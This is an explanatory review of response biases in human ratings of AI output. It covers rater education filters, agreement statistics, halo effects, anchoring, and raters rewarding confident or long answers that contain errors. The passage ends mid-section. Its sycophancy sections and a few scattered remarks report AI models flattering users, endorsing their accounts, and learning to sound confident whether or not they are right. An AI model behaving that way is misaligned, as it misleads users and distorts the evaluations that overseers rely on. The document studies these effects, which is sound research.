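# Response Biases in Human Ratings of AI Output, and the Effect of Restricting Raters by Education

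## What does a human rating of AI output measure?

In human evaluation, people known as raters judge an AI system's output, such as a summary, a story or a piece of advice. Developers use these judgements to choose between systems and to train new ones, and researchers use them as the standard for testing automatic scoring methods. Raters are often members of an online survey panel who are paid for a few minutes' work.

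A score depends on both the text and the rater. Raters have their own ideas of good writing and their own habits of answering questions. An influence of this kind is a response bias when it pushes scores in a consistent direction. Many researchers try to guard against poor data by admitting only raters who report a certain level of education, usually a bachelor's degree. Whether this helps depends on what the scores are for, and "quality" can mean many different things.

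### From recruitment to a final score

A typical study starts on Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, marketplaces where researchers post paid tasks. Both platforms keep records on their members, so researchers can set eligibility filters before anyone sees the task. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that ask clarifying questions, required English as a first language, at least 200 completed studies, and an approval rate (the share of a member's past work that researchers accepted) above 99%. It did not require a degree. Of the 188 people who finished, it excluded eight for failing attention checks, easy questions that catch people who are not reading.

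The rater then gets instructions and makes a judgement, which takes one of two forms. In an absolute rating, the rater scores one output on a scale, for example 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed. *RAVEL* (2026), an evaluation of AI writing, used absolute ratings from 36 people with a background in writing and at least a bachelor's degree. Two of them scored each text. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which concerns answers to questions about very long videos, used pairwise comparisons. Three raters saw each pair and had to choose A or B. The researchers randomised the position of the answer they expected to win, so that a habit of clicking the first option would not favour either side. One question in ten was an attention check, and the researchers discarded all ratings from anyone who failed one.

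The last step is to combine the ratings. Researchers usually average absolute ratings, as in *RAVEL*. They can combine pairwise comparisons by taking a majority vote or by calculating a win rate, which is the share of an output's comparisons that it wins.

### Why researchers ask for a degree

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, compared human-written ways out of moral dilemmas with those written by three language models. For the pairwise comparisons they hired 61 raters on Prolific, of whom 35 had an undergraduate degree, 21 a master's and five a doctorate. Besides a degree, raters needed native-level English, an approval rate of at least 96%, five earlier AI evaluation tasks and some experience of pairwise comparison.

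One reason to restrict raters by education is reading ability. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a study of how people rank and select words, required participants to have an undergraduate degree and English as a primary language "to ensure strong English proficiency". To select for careful work, it relied on track record rather than the degree, requiring an approval rate of 95% and 1,000 earlier submissions.

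Others take education as a sign that a rater will be careful. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected background data on its 115 raters, partly to assess their reliability, and counted it in the panel's favour that nearly 65% held a university degree. Another reason to prefer graduates is statistical. If they read instructions and use a scale in similar ways, their scores will vary less, and a study will need fewer raters.

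Papers seldom give enough detail for readers to check any of this. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported how raters were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported the raters' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for only 18.7%. Papers that used people to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset.

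### Satisfaction, correctness and professional standards

Suppose the graduates all read well and take care. Their scores still need something to be right or wrong about.

Some studies use ratings to measure how satisfied users are. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is claimed to measure, so in these studies it depends on how closely the panel's scores match the satisfaction of the target population, the people whose judgement is being studied. Users cannot be mistaken about what pleases them, but the panel's scores can easily misrepresent users' satisfaction if the raters have different tastes.

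If a rating is meant to measure correctness, it is valid to the extent that it matches the facts, such as whether a sum is right or a source supports a summary. How many readers like the answer is irrelevant. In practice, people do not always prefer the more correct answer. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024) analysed votes from a public site where users compare chatbots, and estimated that an answer with fewer severe errors wins only about 63% of its comparisons, all else equal.

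A rating can also measure whether an output meets a professional standard. Such a rating is valid if it matches the score that competent practitioners would give if they carefully applied the standards of their field. An answer to someone in distress may comfort the reader and contain no false statement, yet still be something no counsellor should send. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on a system that writes emotional support messages, therefore hired five raters with graduate training in psychology. That training provides domain expertise, which a degree in some other subject does not.

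Choi and colleagues collected more than one kind of judgement, and the results did not always agree. Their Prolific raters found the "reframed" solutions from one model, Qwen 3.5, the least feasible. These solutions won 33.8% of their comparisons on feasibility, against 43.0% for solutions written by people. Separate evaluators, whom the researchers had picked for their skill at writing such solutions, used a checklist instead and rated Qwen slightly above the human writers on both feasibility items. These results cannot show which group was right, because the two groups were doing somewhat different tasks.

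Even within one panel of raters, scores for different aspects of quality can be unrelated. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites an analysis of summaries from 2004 in which scores for language quality had almost no correlation with scores for how much of the source the summary covered. A rater who has to give one overall score must weigh these aspects against each other, and if the instructions don't include weights, each rater will choose their own.

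### A model of one rating

A simple equation helps to keep these influences apart. Write a rater's score of an item as

X = q + b + s + e

- **q** is the intended quality: the score the item deserves on the target the study has chosen.
- **b** is the shared bias: the push that features of the item, such as its length or tone, give to scores across the panel.
- **s** is the rater's severity, written as a signed offset. A harsh rater might have s = −0.5 and a lenient one s = +0.5, on every item.
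- **e** is the remaining error: a slip, a bad mood, a personal taste that the other raters do not share.

The meanings of q and b depend on what the ratings are meant to measure. Suppose raters like a confident tone and score confident texts 0.6 points higher. If the ratings are meant to predict user satisfaction, and users enjoy that tone as much as the raters do, the 0.6 points belong in q. If the ratings are meant to measure correctness, the same 0.6 points belong in b.

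Response bias includes both b and s, since both are systematic and neither is the quality in question. A response style is a narrower kind of bias, a person's habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the content. The simplest example is constant severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also describes centrality, where a rater uses only the middle of the scale (3 to 5 on a 7-point scale, say), and extremity, where a rater favors the ends.

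A constant offset cannot represent these habits. A rater who halves every distance from the midpoint of 4 gives a 5 to a text that deserves a 6, and a 3 to a text that deserves a 2. In the equation, these differences of −1 and +1 have to go into e, even though they are not random. If most of the panel shares this habit, the average ratings of good and bad texts will be closer together than they should be.

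Specialists in testing use a more flexible version, the many-facet Rasch model. In the form that appears in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), it gives the odds that a rater awards the next higher category, c + 1, rather than category c:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the text, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the strictness of the criterion (high marks may be harder to earn for coherence than for relevance), and τ_c is the height of the step between the two categories. ρ has the opposite sign to s, so harsher raters have higher values of ρ. One extra unit of severity reduces the odds that the rater chooses the higher category to about 37% of what they were.

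Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let the steps between scale points vary by rater, so their model also captures centrality, the tendency to favour the middle of the scale. They fitted it to 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 trained raters. Some raters were consistently harsh or lenient, and one kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these rater effects changed the ranking of the summarisation systems.

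Adjusting for differences between raters improves on raw averages, but θ still estimates q + b, where q is the output's quality and b is the bias that its text produces in all raters. Comparing raters with one another can't separate b from q, because they all share the bias.

### A thousand raters and the wrong winner

In a hypothetical study of correctness, raters score two texts. Text A has an intended quality of q = 3.0, and its confident tone adds a shared bias of b = +0.6. Text B has a higher intended quality, q = 3.4, and is plainly written, so its shared bias is b = 0.

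If severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.6 around an average of zero, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.8, then a single score has a standard deviation of 1.0, which is a lot of noise on a 5-point scale. Averaging over a thousand raters cancels out most of this noise and reduces the standard error of each mean to about 0.03. The means settle near 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B, so A almost certainly scores higher, even though it is the worse text.

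Compare what happens with smaller panels, if every rater scores both texts:

| Raters | Standard error of the gap between A and B | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | practically 100% |

The last column assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. With ten raters, the better text still wins 29% of the time because of random error, but with a thousand it almost never wins. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, while shared bias stays the same, so adding 990 raters makes the wrong result more consistent. A confidence interval doesn't reveal this bias, because it describes only the scatter from s and e.

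Pairwise comparison removes the effect of rater severity, since a harsh rater is equally harsh on both texts, but it does not fix the study. The confident tone can still sway the choice, and about 57% of the raters would pick A.

A bias that the whole panel shares does less harm when it is the same for every text. If the raters score every text half a point too high, the ranking is unchanged, and only a claim such as "this system scores 4 out of 5" is wrong. Gehrmann and colleagues draw a related distinction between selecting the best model and characterising how good it is. The bias must be equal across texts for the first purpose and absent for the second.

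If graduates read better and take more care, requiring a degree would reduce e. If they also have similar habits, it would reduce the spread of s. Both gains are worthwhile, but the requirement could change b only if graduates respond differently from other raters to features like a confident tone, which is an empirical question.

### What agreement between raters can tell

Researchers usually defend their ratings with an agreement statistic, which measures how closely raters' scores match. The simplest one, the share of items that two raters rate the same way, can make the ratings look more reliable than they are. If each rater accepts 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

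Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two raters agree on 88% of items, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Plain kappa counts a one-point disagreement on a 5-point scale the same as a four-point one, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) rightly treats as a mistake for ordered scores. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. In the summary data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found weighted kappas from .31 to .50. The value for factual accuracy was .50, even though raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time. The researchers attributed the low values to skew, because most raters gave 7s freely and chance agreement was therefore high.

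The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four experts scored product ideas from teams, most of which had worked with a language model. The harshest expert gave an average score of 3.05 and the most lenient 5.36. Differences between raters had a variance of 1.089, compared with 0.292 for differences between teams and their proposals and 0.629 for everything else. The items therefore account for only about 15% of the variation. Excluding the consistent differences in harshness between raters raises this to 32%. The second figure is fairer for comparing teams, because all four experts scored every team, so those differences affected every team equally.

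The term "intraclass correlation" can refer to different quantities. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, uses it for the share of variation that comes from the *raters*, so a high value there is bad.

The usual intraclass correlation is the variance of quality plus shared bias (q + b) divided by the total variance. Suppose texts differ in quality with a variance of 0.25, and severity and error together have a variance of 1.0. The intraclass correlation is then 0.20. If the raters also favor a confident tone, which varies between texts with a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to quality, the correlation rises to 0.33, and half of the variance the raters share comes from tone.

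## What do raters reward when nobody defines good quality?

Agreement statistics can't show which features of a text raters reward. Researchers find that out by comparing the scores with something else they know about the text, such as errors that other people marked or that the researchers planted. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used marked errors and then varied the tone of the texts. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so their error rates don't describe current systems. Their findings about raters could still hold, and two studies from 2026 allow a partial check.

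### One overall score and ten kinds of error

Hosking and colleagues hired native English speakers on Prolific to rate news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Raters needed a perfect approval record, but the study did not require a degree. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of raters scored each text from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by whatever criteria they thought important. The only guidance was to imagine being the user and ask how happy they would be with the response.

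A separate group answered yes or no to a checklist of ten errors. Five were easy to see: refusing a reasonable request, repetition, poor grammar, ignoring the requested format, and going off topic. Three others were harmful content, claiming to do things a chatbot cannot do, and self-contradiction. The last two concerned truth: factual errors, which are false statements about the world, and inconsistencies, which misstate something in the request, as when a summary changes what the article said.

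The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the error marks. Each weight is the expected drop in score when that error is present, and the method (Lasso) sets a weight to zero if the error type adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten types kept a weight. Refusal lowered the score the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. The other four types were the rarest, each in under 1% of outputs, so the result doesn't mean that raters tolerate harmful content.

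Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't notice them, rather than because they don't care much about truth. Refusals are easy to see, and agreement on them was 0.94 on a chance-corrected scale, against 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to find. Raters were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, and earned £0.60 for each pair of texts. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, or less than three minutes per pair. A rater who is satisficing, that is, giving an acceptable answer with little effort, could easily skip the lookups. Unreliable marks also pull a regression weight towards zero, so the real penalty for a factual error that raters notice may be larger than the estimate.

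The checklist changed what people rewarded. Raters in the second group looked for errors and then also gave an overall score. For almost every error type, their overall scores were more closely related to the errors marked than were the scores of people who had never seen the checklist. Hosking and colleagues call this priming. An overall score collected alongside a checklist therefore doesn't measure the same thing as one collected alone.

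The chatbot users whose votes Li and colleagues analysed were also fairly insensitive to errors, even though they were judging answers to their own questions. To separate the influences on each vote, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, grade each answer on 29 properties. Having fewer severe errors raised an answer's chance of winning to 63%. Having fewer moderate errors raised it only to 52%, and having fewer minor ones made no difference (49%). When GPT-4-Turbo voted instead, having fewer severe errors raised the chance to 76%. These figures probably overstate the difference between people and the model, because the model was voting on errors it had identified itself.

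### The halo effect

Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters two responses from the same model, one of which, called a distractor, answered a completely different request. Raters scored the distractor lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

Raters marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the distractors, even though pairing a response with the wrong request makes its facts no less true and the response no more likely to contradict itself. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decide early that a response is bad and then expect to find errors in it. Some raters may also have checked the facts against the request on the screen, despite instructions not to. The halo effect did not extend to marks for repetition, refusal and formatting.

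Tian and Li (2026), in *How undergraduate art students evaluate ChatGPT-generated art interpretations*, found a much stronger pattern with a newer model. They asked 134 students at a Chinese university to rate ten texts by ChatGPT-5, each about a work of American art. The seven rating items included the detail of the formal analysis, the rigour of the reasoning and how far the text inspired learning. Scores on six of the items had an average correlation of 0.904 with one another, so students who rated the formal analysis highly tended to rate the reasoning highly too. The seventh item, on whether the text avoided stereotypes and cultural simplification, was less closely correlated with the others, averaging 0.532.

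Part of the 0.904 probably comes from differences in how severely students rate, because a generous student gives high scores on every item. Tian and Li report reliability coefficients for each artwork separately, and these imply an average correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 among the seven items. That is still high for questions that are supposed to measure different things.

The students' scores barely distinguished one text from another. Differences between students accounted for 37% of the variance and differences between texts for 0.2%. The best-rated and worst-rated texts were 0.09 points apart on a 5-point scale. The texts may have been about equally good, since one model wrote all ten from the same prompt. No expert checked the texts for accuracy, so nobody knows whether the students overlooked anything. The students also knew that ChatGPT was the source, which may have affected their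 scores. The study does show that people in higher education can give something close to a single overall impression even when they rate seven carefully defined items.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the models' style. They told the models to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew the topic very well, or to be cautious and uncertain. Other instructions were to use technical language or words suitable for a child. Separate groups of raters scored overall quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each text was.

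Because a change of tone might change the real number of errors, the researchers labelled 300 examples themselves to estimate that number. The table gives the percentage of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Errors marked by raters | Errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
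| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters missed most errors in every condition. Their marks also moved in the wrong direction, which matters more for comparing systems. By the researchers' count, assertive texts contained about twice as many errors as cautious ones, but raters found fewer than a third as many errors in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. The results for inconsistency were similar. Raters marked 2.6% of assertive texts as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 19.3%. Complex language had no significant effect on the raters' marks for factual errors.

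The researchers knew the hypothesis when they labelled the texts, and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but it can't explain why raters marked more errors in them.

Overall scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear, since raters may see a good answer as more confident. The wording of the rating form adds to this doubt, because raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive. The hidden instructions provide better evidence about cause, because texts written to be assertive scored slightly higher than those written without an instruction, and texts written to be cautious scored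 lowest.

Some of that last penalty was deserved, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and some of the other answers were useless. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin.

These preferences matter beyond evaluation because developers also train models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Llama 2 13B, which was trained this way, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Command 52B, which was tuned on preference scores by another method, sounded less assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and it can't be more than that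 because the models differ in too many other ways.

Training could also strengthen a mild human preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how people and reward models choose between two answers that differ in one stylistic feature. The reward models chose answers with jargon or vague statements more often than people did. Their choices were closer to people's for structured answers. Language models acting as judges also favoured vague and sycophantic answers more than people did.

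### Long wrong answers and short right ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers, so they knew where the errors were. They took 40 questions that need no special knowledge and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each, which they then corrected by hand. Some versions were accurate, some contained minor factual errors such as invented names, and some contained major ones, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Other versions had correct facts but the spelling or grammar of someone still learning English. Each type came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words.

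Two groups of raters compared the versions in pairs, with ties allowed. One group was 377 Mechanical Turk workers. The other was 20 "experts", who qualified by having a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Mechanical Turk workers | Raters with a master's degree |
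|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Grammatical errors, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

Among the Mechanical Turk workers, a long answer with several major errors had an expected score of 58% against a short answer with none. The graduates rated the short answer higher. They also rated answers with bad grammar well above answers with factual errors, while the workers rated the two about equally.

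Wu and Aji's results seem to support an education restriction, especially the large difference on major errors, but the study can't separate the effect of a degree from the effect of time and pay. The graduates cost more to hire and spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the workers could submit after 20 seconds. The graduates also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, or about 33 for each version, so gaps of a few dozen points could be chance.

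Asking about accuracy directly did not help the workers much in telling correct answers from wrong ones. When Wu and Aji collected separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, short answers with major errors received an accuracy rating of 955 from the workers, compared with 963 for correct short answers. A halo effect could explain this result, but it is also possible that the workers never checked the facts.

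How much raters reward length itself depends on how much the lengths differ. Doubling a correct answer from 50 words to 100 gave it an expected score of 67% among the workers. Wu and Aji note that level of detail was one of the criteria, so raters had some reason to prefer the longer text. Hosking and colleagues named no criteria for their overall scores, and found that raters liked longer responses until the text became repetitive. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses data in which most pairs were nearly equal in length, so length could not decide many of the comparisons. Preferred answers in that data averaged 956 characters, and rejected ones averaged 940.

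### Inaccurate medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether the public could recognise poor medical advice. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health forum, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI answers, rating 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the 44% is not a guide to the accuracy of current models.

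The researchers recruited 300 participants, 100 for each of three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, which is no better than chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Participants in the second experiment judged the answers without knowing their source. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their average trust ratings on a 5-point scale were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85, respectively. Only the accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on either measure, so the evidence supports only the claim that participants trusted inaccurate AI advice about as much as a doctor's. They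 were also about as willing to follow inaccurate AI advice as a doctor's. Length can't explain these results, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that the doctors were posting on a forum and probably weren't trying to give the most thorough answers they could. Some of their posts are hard to follow. Six other physicians graded both kinds of answer without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy, so participants who preferred the AI answers were not necessarily wrong.

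The accuracy labels are also somewhat doubtful, because the physicians who sorted the AI answers knew that AI had written them, and physicians in this study graded AI answers more harshly when they knew the source. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may have been better than the label suggests. Even so, lay approval fell only from 95% for the high-accuracy group to 87% for the low-accuracy group.

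### Agreement with the user

Li and colleagues studied which answers chatbot users voted for. When users expressed an opinion in their question, as they did in 388 cases, supporting that opinion helped an answer win the vote more than any other property did. Users gave little credit to answers that corrected their mistakes. Admitting the model's limits was among the three least popular properties in all nine groups of requests that the paper singles out.

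Votes on a public site can't show whether raters reward agreement itself, since an agreeable answer may also be better in other ways. Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree too readily, give stronger evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants. In its 2025 preprint, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average, in both hypothetical and live conversations. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

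People reward agreement only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated responses to personal and work conflicts, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose as the responses went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, and fell once they became sycophantic. Participants also often found heavy flattery less warm. Most of all, people seem to dislike being contradicted. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an "objective" version of an assistant an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

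Mild agreement is also harder to notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They distinguished comforting a person from endorsing that person's account of events, such as who was to blame. The model endorsed people's accounts more and offered fewer alternative interpretations when told to act as a close friend than when told to act as a therapist. Both roles made it more comforting than the default.

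The researchers asked 94 American adults to look for these behaviours, with about three people rating each response. By majority vote, they detected 60% (18 of 30) of the cases of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked, and 86% of the equivalent cases of comforting. Endorsement is hard to judge even with training, as the two clinical raters' weighted kappa for it was only 0.40.

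Lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. So the older pattern holds only in part. When text is fluent and kindly written, people still miss something that specialists consider important, but here they did not reward agreement. One reason may be that the friend's replies were only about 0.3 standard deviations higher on endorsement. Another may be that the raters were reading a stranger's post, and flattery is less appealing when it is aimed at someone else. This suggests that hired raters could underestimate how much real users like being told they are right.

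### When is a preference for tone a bias?

Tone and clarity are arguably part of quality. Readers get more from an answer they can follow, and people in distress may not listen to advice that sounds cold. Shekar and colleagues' participants said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' (4.58 and 4.48 against 3.97), and it is reasonable to prefer an answer you can understand. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, describes the influence of style as difficult to separate from genuine user preference. Statistical adjustment for style can therefore remove something that users value.

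The objection is largely right for studies of user satisfaction, as long as the raters share the users' tastes. Hosking and colleagues asked their first group of raters how happy they would be with each response, so the low weight those raters gave to factual errors may accurately reflect their satisfaction at the moment of reading. But someone who later wastes a bottle of gin on a false recipe will be less pleased with its confident tone, so a study of satisfaction after use should treat any extra points for a tone that hid the error as bias.

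If a study measures correctness, any preference for tone is a bias. The best defence of raters is that confident people often do know more, so a rater who can't check the facts may reasonably use confidence as a clue. With the models of 2023, this clue was misleading because assertive texts contained more errors. Complex language was a slightly useful clue, since complex texts contained fewer errors than simple ones, but raters made little use of it. Nobody can know in advance which clues will work for a new system. A clue may also stop working once developers train on ratings that reward it, because a model can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

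Ratings of clarity need a little more care, because readers can feel that they have understood a text when they haven't. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of stylistic habits in AI writing, recommends scoring readability separately from faithfulness to the source and adding comprehension tests. If readers answer more questions correctly about the text rated clearer, that text is easier to understand, though it may still be inaccurate.

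Professional standards usually cover tone. A doctor should explain plainly and express doubt where the evidence is uncertain, so raters who mark down every hedge depart from the standard. A counsellor should be warm. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that even endorsement can be right when someone really has been treated unfairly. The bias is the difference between what the panel awards for a feature and what competent practitioners would award. If practitioners would give a warm reply an extra 0.2 points and a lay panel gives it 0.6, then 0.2 belongs in q, the intended quality, and 0.4 in b, the shared bias. Researchers can calculate that split only if practitioners have scored some of the same replies.

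## How do the questionnaire and the setting shift scores?

Scores can change even when the text stays the same, because of how the form asks its questions, what raters believe about the source, or the conditions they work in. For example, the error checklist in Hosking and colleagues' study changed the overall scores given by the people who filled it in.

Researchers can isolate the effects of the questionnaire and the setting better than the effect of tone. They show all raters the same outputs, change one thing about the form or the setting, and randomly assign raters to the versions. Any difference in average scores beyond chance then comes from that change.

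### A reference reply worth 100 points

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or fact one sees. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested whether it affects ratings of chatbot replies. Earlier work had found that raters are more consistent when the form shows a reference reply with a score of 100 and asks them to score other replies against it. Santhanam and colleagues suspected that the scores were more consistent because raters stayed close to the 100.

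Researchers recruited 77 Mechanical Turk workers, 66 of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. Each worker scored 50 sets of replies for readability and for coherence, meaning how well a reply fits the conversation. Workers could enter any number as a score. About half of them saw a reference reply with a score of 100, and the rest did not. The researchers also varied whether the readability and coherence questions appeared on the same screen.

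| Layout | Average score without the anchor | Average score with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| One question per screen | 61.3 | 69.0 |

The anchor moved the average about a third of the way to 100 when both questions were on one screen, and about a fifth of the way when they were on separate screens. On one screen, the effect was larger for readability (65.0 to 83.1) than for coherence (52.9 to 62.7).

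The anchor also raised agreement in that version, from an intraclass correlation of 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. Some of this could be a real improvement, because one person's 50 on an open-ended scale may be another's 80, and a common reference gives everyone the same unit. But people would also agree more if the number pulled all their scores towards it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, or the effect of the number from the effect of reading a good reply. It also had only about 20 people in each group, and the chatbots were far weaker than today's.

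An anchor that every rater sees may do little harm to the ranking of replies. If it moves all scores a third of the way to 100, replies that would have scored 40 and 70 get 60 and 80. The better reply still ranks higher, but the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20, and both replies look better than they are.

### The order and grouping of questions

In a pairwise comparison, raters might favour whichever output they read last. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference towards the second response in its dataset of human judgements. Position may not explain this difference, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. Language models acting as judges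 showed more bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time. Position seems to have little effect on human raters on average, although individuals may have opposite biases that cancel out.

Evidence on how a rating scale's direction affects scores comes only from ordinary surveys. MeasuringU, a user-research firm, re-examined studies of whether people favour the options on the left. An earlier review had estimated the effect at about 7.5% of the scale's range, but the four studies with credible estimates averaged only 0.6%, or about 0.02 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The most recent of the four, with 546 IBM employees, found a difference of 1% that was not statistically significant.

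The same review found that scores can fall when people answer a questionnaire a second time, a larger effect that researchers had sometimes mistaken for a left-side bias. In one study, 858 students in Taiwan answered questions about personal distress twice, a week apart, and their scores fell by an average of 3.3% of the range. The drop was largest among university students who got an identical form both times. Nobody knows whether ratings of AI output fall in the same way. If they do, a study in which everyone scores system A before system B will make B look worse than it is.

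Ordinary surveys also provide most of the evidence on wording. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives an example in which people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements. Wording affects answers to questions about opinions more than answers to questions about facts. If this also holds for AI output, wording will affect ratings of overall quality more than judgments about whether a date is right.

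The same paper cites an experiment on grouping questions, which used tweets rather than AI output. When two questions shared a screen, people marked 41.3% of the tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. In a version that changed the order of the questions, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. The share marked offensive was about six points lower, although the tweets were no less offensive.

Asking raters to score several qualities at once also makes the halo effect more likely. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which describes a contest between text-generation systems, therefore collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately. Raters who judged naturalness did not see the data the text was supposed to express, so they could not mark down a fluent sentence for leaving out a fact.

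In Santhanam and colleagues' study, among workers who saw no anchor, agreement on coherence was 0.76 when they rated readability on the same screen and only 0.15 when coherence had its own screen. Workers in the one-screen version may have based both scores on readability, which is easier to judge. With 18 people in each group this is only a guess, but it is a reason to distrust high agreement on a vague quality rated on the same screen as a clear one.

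### Rating a model by its description

Raters may also have expectations about the system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people use one model but believe they are using another.

The study recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each of them one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, or one of three Claude models of increasing strength. Participants first read a page with the name, release year, and reasoning, speed and creativity scores of a model from the same family. For a third of them, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third read about a stronger model, so theirs was oversold. A GPT-3.5 user in this group might have believed they were using GPT-5. The last third read about a weaker model, so theirs was undersold.

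Participants rated the model before and after using it. One questionnaire asked about usefulness and ease of use on a 5-point scale, and another about intelligence on a 7-point scale. These were the average ratings before anyone had typed a word:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

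The oversold and undersold groups were 0.43 standard deviations apart on the first questionnaire and 0.66 apart on the second.

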